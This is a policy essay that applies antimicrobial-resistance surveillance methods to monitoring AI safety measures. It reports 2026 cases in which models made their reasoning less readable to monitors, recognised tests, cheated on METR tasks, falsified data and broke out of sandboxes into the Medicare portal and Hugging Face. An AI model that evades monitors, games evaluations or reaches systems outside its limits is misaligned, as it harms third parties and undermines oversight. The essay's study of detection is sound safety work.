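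A fair test of surveillance would compare similar places with and without it, but the places without it often can't supply the data. Two laboratories, one in France and one in Sweden, found the first KPC isolates linked to Greece, in patients who had been in Greek hospitals. Without those two laboratories, Greece's record would have started later and its response would have looked faster. Israel allows a better comparison than most countries, but it introduced screening, isolation and national reporting as part of one effort, so nobody can separate the effect of the information from that of the control measures.

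Reviews of surveillance haven't filled this gap. *Quality and Utility of Information Captured by Surveillance Systems* (Al-Haboubi, Glover and colleagues, 2021) found 43 studies from 18 countries that assessed surveillance systems on 11 attributes. Most concerned systems that count tuberculosis cases, which is a different task from detecting a new resistance. *Strengthening antimicrobial resistance surveillance systems* (Do, Assefa and colleagues, 2023) examined 46 articles on what helps or hinders countries in running surveillance and using the data. Both reviews are useful to people who run surveillance programmes, but a programme that scores well on its data doesn't necessarily reduce deaths.

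No review seems to have measured whether resistance surveillance itself improves patients' outcomes or slows resistance. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of the response, since an alert can help only if somebody acts on it. Still, a health authority that sets up a new alert system could connect its hospitals in random order over two or three years and compare how far resistant strains spread in hospitals with and without alerts. For this comparison, it would have to collect isolates from every hospital from the start, including those not yet connected.

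## How AI developers learned that safety measures had failed

Resistance surveillance has decades of records, whereas most of the comparable evidence on AI dates from 2026. Some of it comes from tests that developers and outside evaluators repeat on each new model. The rest comes from incidents in which AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) did things their developers had tried to prevent. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so they are a poor basis for comparing developers.

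### Can a monitor still read the reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and OpenAI uses a second model, the monitor, to check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that this kind of monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

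OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test, in which the model does a task, the monitor answers a question about what the model did, and researchers compare the answer with the truth. In some tasks, the researchers insert a hint, and the monitor must determine whether it influenced the result. The score is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

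When the monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and was sometimes blank. When the monitor had access only to the model's actions, it scored higher on Astra, though in one test this was because Astra concealed a forbidden act more clumsily than Sol did. With access to both, the monitor still generally did worse on Astra.

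Another test measured how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lower case. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and an earlier model, GPT-5.5, 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to write reasoning that misleads a monitor. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it asked the model to evade detection, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

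These results show that the safety measure has weakened, probably because the model is more capable. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing anything down, and OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose along with that ability. The company is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that grading the reasoning during training didn't cause the change, and quite confident that Astra's new internal design didn't either. Several outside experts still told Fortune (2026) that the design alarmed them, because other companies might take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

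OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, but the monitor judged the runs partly by the models' reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

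Such a large loss of sensitivity is unlikely because many serious acts, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning. Astra also did better in tests where something blocked its way. After a warning or a refusal of access, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the drop in flags may exaggerate it.

### Models that recognise a test

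Unlike bacteria in a laboratory, an AI model might behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually measure it by counting how often the possibility of a test appears in the model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, it appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original work sessions, which came from several models.

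Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own scenarios. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At Astra's highest level of effort, the rate was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness, the low rates of dishonesty were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

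Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the test overstates the danger. But AISI notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

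OpenAI tried to correct for the problem by excluding every replayed task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding these tasks helps, but it misses cases where a model recognized a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less.

Higher evaluation awareness is evidence that the test is failing. Good results no longer prove as much as they did, but this doesn't show that the training meant to keep Astra safe has become weaker. Better models probably make the problem worse, because they are likely to be better at noticing flaws in a simulation.

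### An estimate that depended on how cheating was scored

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into a different problem when it evaluated Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

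Sol often improved its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task prohibited. METR detected more of this cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the results without this rule.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
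| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researchers leave out the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 20 hours by the first method, 20 hours by the second and above 20 hours by the third. With Sol, leaving out those attempts also left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

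METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The spread from 11 to 270 hours therefore shows that the test was failing. The cheating is also evidence that training hadn't made Sol follow the rules, although METR thinks the wording of the tasks affects how often models cheat.

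METR nevertheless found the result partly reassuring, because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had picked up other incidents. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had fewer flags and that its reasoning was less informative. That fits METR's concern, but successful training would also reduce flags.

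METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the report. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Medicare portal

A week before METR published its report, OpenAI's monitoring had missed a break-in. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States, the date some accounts give), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public model.

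OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which gives a timeline based on government papers. The company had begun searching billions of past test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face described below, and found the breach during that search. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

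At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 more passed before the email. CARAlert generally receives a confirmed case within seven days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning first, as a laboratory can do for its own hospital.

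The warning then took time to reach anyone who could act on it. OpenAI had emailed it to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the public learned of it on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

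In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, ministers describe the hack's impact as relatively minor, and OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. For almost three months, however, the portal had a weakness that someone with worse intentions could also have found.

### Other incidents in 2026

The table compares the Medicare breach with four other cases. "Unclear" means that press accounts don't settle the point.

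| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unclear | Weeks before publication | Unclear | 4 September | Unclear |
| Test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
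| Test breach (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September | Unclear |

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was the main driver. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

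According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. On 31 July, ThaiCERT noted in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) that further investigation had shown the agents had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported.

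OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the attack could have led to an earlier response. It had a record of the Medicare breach 19 days before the attack began. Finding that record in time might not have prevented the attack, because the Medicare agent was allowed on the internet and the July agents were not. But it would have shown that a model on an ordinary research task might break into a system that refused it access.

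OpenAI missed the breach partly because the Medicare agent was running in an evaluation, which its monitoring did not cover. Before Astra, OpenAI monitored its staff's coding sessions and many training runs. It has since extended monitoring to every run in which Astra uses tools, including evaluations and outside customers' use.

Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed the wiki incident. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, which served much the same purpose as stored isolates. OpenAI admitted the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used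 a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had known about it for weeks.

Other organisations then searched their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits, none visible to readers, by agents linked to OpenAI. The agents had also sent its sites millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). If they did, Wikimedia felt the effects about five months before the cause became public. Similarly, malaria staff in Cambodia saw treatments fail years before anyone confirmed the cause.

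Less is known about the other developers. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had disclosed breaches of three organisations during tests going back to April. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article in the local Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, states that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach came before it if Anadolu's date is right. In August, Meta confirmed a press report that one of its models had breached another company's systems.

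Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced their incidents to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents in July had worked around their restrictions. The difference resembles the one between a weed that survives because the sprayer's nozzle was clogged and a weed that survives a full dose of herbicide. Incidents in wrongly configured test environments are little evidence of whether proper containment would hold, but they show what a model may do when containment is missing. Such configuration mistakes also seem to be common.

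### Why the number of incidents is a poor guide to the trend

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Many of the notices concern older events, because OpenAI began its review only after the Hugging Face attack. Just as a hospital finds more carriers when it screens more patients, OpenAI found more incidents once it started looking, so the total doesn't mean that safety measures failed more often in September than in May.

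The count will probably keep rising for the same reason. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which the company says could take months. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case so far. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) had announced that two outside testing partners had found further incidents in their own evaluations.

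To estimate a trend, OpenAI would need to search the same share of runs from each month with the same method and report how many it searched. Without that number, a rise in incidents could come from more capable models, heavier use of agents or a more thorough search.

According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and copied them to outside websites. OpenAI had unlinked the images from users' accounts to protect privacy, so it couldn't tell whose they were, and some of the people affected will never receive a notice.

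### Pauses, repairs and a cancelled release

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in August. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at 20 September, although some reports say 28 September. Press Trust of India also dated the incident to 20 September, so OpenAI seems to have noticed this failure and begun to respond within about a day, far sooner than with Medicare.

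During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training.

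The company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a route that takes more effort could still exist. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

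Such reviews depend on cooperation from the developer's staff. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it described as breaches of its confidentiality rules, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face attack, though he considered that communication part of his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out. Even if that is true, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outside investigators.

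OpenAI has also changed how it reports incidents, publishing principles on 16 September that commit it to being open about misbehaviour by its agents even when the risk is still uncertain. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI seems to have acted on these results before any harm occurred. Cancelling a release is expensive, so the decision suggests that OpenAI takes such results seriously.

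OpenAI treated the loss of monitorability differently. It released the original Astra anyway, because it judged that the model's better behaviour outweighed the loss. That judgement may be right, but some of the evidence for better behaviour comes from the monitoring and tests that have become less informative. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe. Unlike the 5% threshold for gonorrhoea, this limit is not given as a number in the system card, so outsiders can't check whether a future model has crossed it.

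## Applying surveillance practice to AI safety measures

A monitoring programme for AI safety measures would need numerical limits and test results that can be compared from one model to the next. The design here is inferred from the resistance programmes described earlier. Parts of it already exist in law or in developers' practice, but the whole has not been tested.

### Defining a failure and an earlier warning sign

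The definition of a failure has to be exact enough that two people reading the same record would classify it the same way. For a measure that confines agents to permitted systems, a failure could be any run in which an agent accesses a system outside its assignment. The counterpart of an alert value would be a milder and more frequent event, such as a blocked attempt. The invented figures below cover 100,000 runs of each release.

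| Event | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to leave the permitted systems | 40 | 150 | 600 |
| Attempt that only the last barrier stopped | 1 | 8 | 45 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A programme that counted only failures would detect nothing until the third release, and the single failure found then could be due to chance. By then, attempts have risen fifteenfold. Counting attempts gives an early warning, but like an alert value, it works only if failures develop gradually. If a new model can exploit a flaw that no earlier model could, it may succeed at the first attempt.

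The programme also has to track the model's behaviour separately from the safety measure's performance. Suppose one model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 runs and a monitor catches 90% of these, missing 10. The next model misbehaves in only 50 of 100,000 runs, but the monitor catches 60% of these, missing 20. Flags have fallen from 90 to 30, which looks like an improvement, but undetected misbehaviour has doubled. To measure the share a monitor catches, testers need runs in which they already know what the model did.

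The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains something similar to an alert value. Developers who follow it sort each risk into measurable tiers. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments and for the chance that someone gets around their safety measures. But the tiers mainly describe what a model can do, failure rates are optional, and the developer chooses both the tiers and the margin.

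### A private set of tests, rerun on old models

When a new model is ready, testers should put it and some stored older models through the same tests. For example, a monitor might flag 2% of the old model's runs in March and, after the developer improves the monitor in June, 3% of the new model's runs in September. If the improved monitor flags 4% of the old model's runs, the new model is the better one, even though the rise from 2% to 3% looks like a decline in safety. The Brussels hospital could answer a similar question about its *E. coli* only because it had frozen the bacteria.

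To rerun a test, a developer would have to keep the whole system in working order, not just the stored model, because the filters, instructions and tools around the model also affect the result. The European Commission's code requires developers to keep documentation of models, tests and safety measures for at least ten years after release, but documentation alone isn't enough to rerun a test.

The tests should be private, because a model trained on them may learn to pass without becoming safer. The code offers some protection by barring developers from training on outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. A fixed set of tests also goes out of date as people find new uses for AI. One compromise would be to replace a quarter of the tests at each release and calculate the trend only from tests given to both the old and new models, just as a resistance trend can be limited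 to hospitals that reported in both years.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

By the formula given earlier, it takes about 30,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of showing it. But if users start 10 million runs a day, the failure happens about 1,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge for evaluation, because test sets are many orders of magnitude smaller than real use.

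Detecting a change takes even more runs. Testers would need about 235,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate has doubled from one to two in 10,000. That may be practical for short chat answers, but probably not for agent tasks that take hours.

These numbers hold only if every run is an independent draw, which isn't the case when prompts are related. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 triggers the failure, and does so half the time. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. Testers who write 300 prompts and run each 100 times also get 30,000 runs, but there is only a 6% chance that their set includes a triggering prompt. Running 30,000 separately chosen prompts once each brings the chance of seeing the failure back to 95%. Minor rewordings of one prompt don't count as separate choices. Agents that communicate aren't independent either, so the attack on Hugging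 Face counts as one incident rather than 700.

The calculation also fails for rare, deliberate misuse. If one run in a million comes from somebody seeking dangerous help, a random sample of 30,000 runs has a 3% chance of including at least one. Such people also don't choose prompts at random. Someone who tries 10,000 variations, each with a one in 10,000 chance of working, has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse or share the prompt that worked. The failure rate among ordinary users doesn't predict the rate among people seeking dangerous help. A programme therefore needs separate tests in which skilled people try to defeat the measure, and the most informative result is probably how much effort they needed.

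*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes a way to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. The method takes the chance that each test prompt produces the unwanted output, measures how this chance grows from the riskiest 1% of prompts to the riskiest 0.1%, and extends the curve to prompts too rare to appear in the test. When 900 samples were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts help testers decide where to look harder, but they are likely to be less accurate if future users write prompts unlike those in the test.

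*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to focus testing on likely failures. Partway through a batch of answers, the method uses the model's internal state to identify the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure, and shifts the remaining effort to them. A weed surveyor who searches around a known resistant field does much the same, but can't easily calculate prevalence from the result. This method weights the answers so that the failure rate can still be calculated. It was more efficient than plain random sampling on safety-related tasks, but outside evaluators could use it only if the developer gave them access to the model's internals.

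Another approach, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of outputs reach a first warning level, a tenth of those reach a second, and the same holds for two more levels, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. Testers can estimate each step from far fewer samples than they would need to estimate the final event directly. According to the paper, an underestimate can hide a real failure, and an overestimate can lead auditors to investigate a false alarm.

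### Ordinary use, complaints and the public-health proposals

Tests cover only what their designers thought of, so the programme should also examine a random sample of ordinary use, taking the same share of runs each month. The sample should include the developer's own experiments, because the Medicare breach happened in an evaluation that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover. Complaints and suspicious cases should be counted separately, like the extra samples in a weed survey.

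Random sampling examines the work of people who have done nothing wrong, so privacy is a serious objection. The European Commission's code lists privacy-preserving logs among its suggested methods, along with anonymous reporting channels and payments to people who find faults. But removing identities can make it impossible to trace the people affected, as OpenAI found with the owners of the images its agents had copied.

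Most recent proposals for monitoring borrow from public health, and several begin by objecting to raw incident counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that such a count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 300 in a year. If use has doubled from 100 million to 200 million sessions, and the share of incidents that people report has risen from 5% to 7.5%, the true rate is 20 incidents per million sessions in both years. The framework estimates the trends in harm and use separately. The paper applies it to conversational AI and self-harm, and reports that even today's imperfect public data allowed a meaningful analysis.

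Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, raise the same objection to incident databases. They describe six phases through which a type of incident emerges, and propose that a panel of specialists, for example in self-driving cars, judge which phase that type has reached. Like Morel and colleagues' two phases for new antibiotics, this approach relies on expert judgement where good figures are missing.

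*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) comes closer to the idea of an alert value. It describes incident records as essential but selective, since they contain only failures visible enough to be reported. It proposes looking instead for precursors of harm across large numbers of routine outputs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) looks to industries that already collect reports of adverse events. In American aviation, for instance, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. Confidential reporting could also suit AI developers' staff, who may be the first to notice that a safety measure is weakening.

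### What developers must report, and how soon

Three legal texts now set deadlines for reporting incidents to an outside body. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table gives the act's terms from the amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The third text, the EU's Code of Practice, is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

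| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved, or reasonable suspicion |
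| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Report on incidents | Yearly from 2027, anonymised | Yearly from 2028, anonymised | No yearly report required of developers |

In both states, developers must send urgent warnings about danger to life to a suitable authority, such as the police.

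Governor Kathy Hochul and New York legislators disagreed about whether the state's reporting deadline should allow time for certainty. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a requirement to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators obtained 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" standard. Sweden and Australia made a similar choice between fast alerts and confirmed ones. The EU code avoids part of the problem by requiring reports in stages. The first contains basic facts, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

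All these deadlines start when the developer knows about or suspects an incident, so none would have made OpenAI find the Medicare breach sooner. If the EU code had applied and the breach had counted as serious, the AI Office should have heard about it within five days of OpenAI finding it. The Australian government did not hear about it for at least 29 days.

Judging by its wording, California's law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. A critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Public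 accounts of the Medicare breach describe nothing of that kind. New York's definition is the same, so its shorter deadline wouldn't have helped.

The European Commission's code comes closest to covering a safety measure that gradually weakens. Developers must reassess their safety framework if they have reason to believe it no longer works well enough, for instance because a safety measure has become materially less effective. The code's examples of information for the AI Office include a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read, which resembles what OpenAI found in Astra. Developers must also generally update the risk report for their most capable models every six months.

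The law firm Latham & Watkins objects in its *EU AI Act* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives developers some leeway, and that its detailed rules may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. The unclear criteria matter more for surveillance, because developers' totals aren't comparable if one reports every break-in and another reports only those that expose personal data.

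The state laws also do little to warn other developers. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, though officials may share the reports with other public bodies. The yearly summaries combine cases and remove names, and an incident in January 2027 might not appear in New York's until a year later. Confidentiality may encourage fuller reports, but another developer with the same weakness needs a technical warning within days. The office that receives the reports could send one without naming the company involved.

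An office can do this only if it has staff who understand the reports. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter made a related complaint about the AI Office in 2025. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said that it was "nobody's job" to scan developments at the frontier of AI. They called for a unit to do so, more staff, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

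### Agreeing on the response beforehand

The two American fluoroquinolone cases show how slow a response can be when people debate it only after the evidence arrives. A developer could agree on a table of responses with an outside body before testing begins. The values here are invented, and the right ones depend on the harm. One failure in 10,000 may be tolerable if an agent deletes a spare copy of a file, but not if it helps somebody make a weapon.

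| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed failure of a new kind | Warn those affected and the outside body within days, and search stored runs for earlier cases |
| The warning sign more than doubles between releases, beyond what chance explains | Postpone wider release until further tests are complete |
| Tests can't rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 | Allow only supervised use |
| The monitor catches less than 80% of known cases | Stop treating a low number of flags as evidence of safety |

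The second and third rows combine a trend with a level, like the better-performing rule in the gonorrhoea simulations. The wording "can't rule out" means the developer must test enough to show that the failure rate is low. A thousand clean runs wouldn't be enough, because the true failure rate could still be three in 1,000, but about 30,000 would be.

This rule will sometimes hold back a good system. A model that fails once in 20,000 runs is twice as safe as the threshold requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 74% chance. A larger test with a few permitted failures would better separate good systems from bad ones, but it would cost more.

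Developers can include such numbers in the report that the European Commission's code requires before release. The report must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report, and if they no longer judge the risks acceptable, they may have to restrict or recall the model. A recall has little effect once people have downloaded a model, so a downloadable model needs stricter thresholds before release.

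### Where the comparison with resistance holds

Some differences between microbes and AI make failures easier to detect, but more make them harder to detect. The last column of the table shows which claims are based on evidence and which are inferred.

| Feature of AI | Effect on detection | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can store and rerun old models | Easier | Inference from the use of stored isolates |
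| Training can favour behaviour that passes a check | Harder | The EU code mentions a version of the problem; the size of the effect is an inference |
| A model may recognise a test | Harder | Tests of models in 2026 |
| Change arrives with each release | Easier to schedule tests, harder to see a trend | Inference |
| People adapt on purpose | Mostly harder | Inference |
| The developer holds most of the data | Easier for the developer, harder for everyone else | Incidents in 2026 |

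Stored models are in some ways better than stored isolates, because testers can make exact copies and run thousands at once. When researchers discover a new kind of failure, they can check every earlier model for it and find out when it began. Researchers did the same when they searched old bacteria for *mcr-1*, but they were limited to the samples that laboratories happened to have kept.

Selection works in a partly similar way in AI training. Suppose a model shows two kinds of bad behaviour, each in 1% of runs, and a check detects 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The check finds problems in 1% of runs, half the true total of 2%. If training then removes exactly what the check detected, 0.1% of runs still show the first kind and 0.9% the second. The true total has fallen by half, but the share of runs in which the same check finds problems has fallen by 82%, to 0.18%. Real training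 is much less tidy, so this example shows only the direction of the effect. The European Commission's code gives a related example of a limitation that developers should disclose, in which training on examples of bad behaviour makes later cases harder to identify. A second check that developers don't use in training would help reveal the gap between the measured and true improvement.

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem with no equivalent in microbiology because an isolate doesn't grow differently when observed. Comparing test results with random samples of ordinary use provides a partial check. If a model fails once in 50,000 test runs but once in 5,000 comparable runs in ordinary use, the tests understate its failure rate. The comparison could still mislead if the model mistakes ordinary use for a test.

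Testers can prepare for a model's release date, whereas resistance can emerge on any day. Between releases, the model usually stays the same, so a rise in failures points to a change in its users, tasks, tools or filters. But a new model can differ sharply from the last, and the doubling times used for gonorrhoea don't apply to such jumps. Testing also has to begin before public release, because an unreleased model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Both state laws partly cover this period by requiring large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

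Bacteria become resistant through mutation and gene transfer, whereas a person can study a filter, change tactics the same day and publish what worked, so a yearly survey would be far too slow. But people also discuss their methods or report them for a reward, so a programme can learn of some weaknesses without finding them in a sample.

A developer can log every run, whereas no hospital can record every infection in its city. Someone still has to examine the logs, and OpenAI's search of its own records took months. Outsiders depend on the developer for data, as they depended on drug makers for data about new antibiotics. Under the EU code, independent evaluators get free access to a developer's most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers normally may not delay publication of the evaluators'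 findings by more than 30 business days.

An outside body could go further by keeping the private tests itself and running them on the developer's computers, much as a reference laboratory repeats a hospital's test. The model would then never leave the company. The developer could still record the questions, so the arrangement would need a ban on training with them and a way to check that the developer obeys it.
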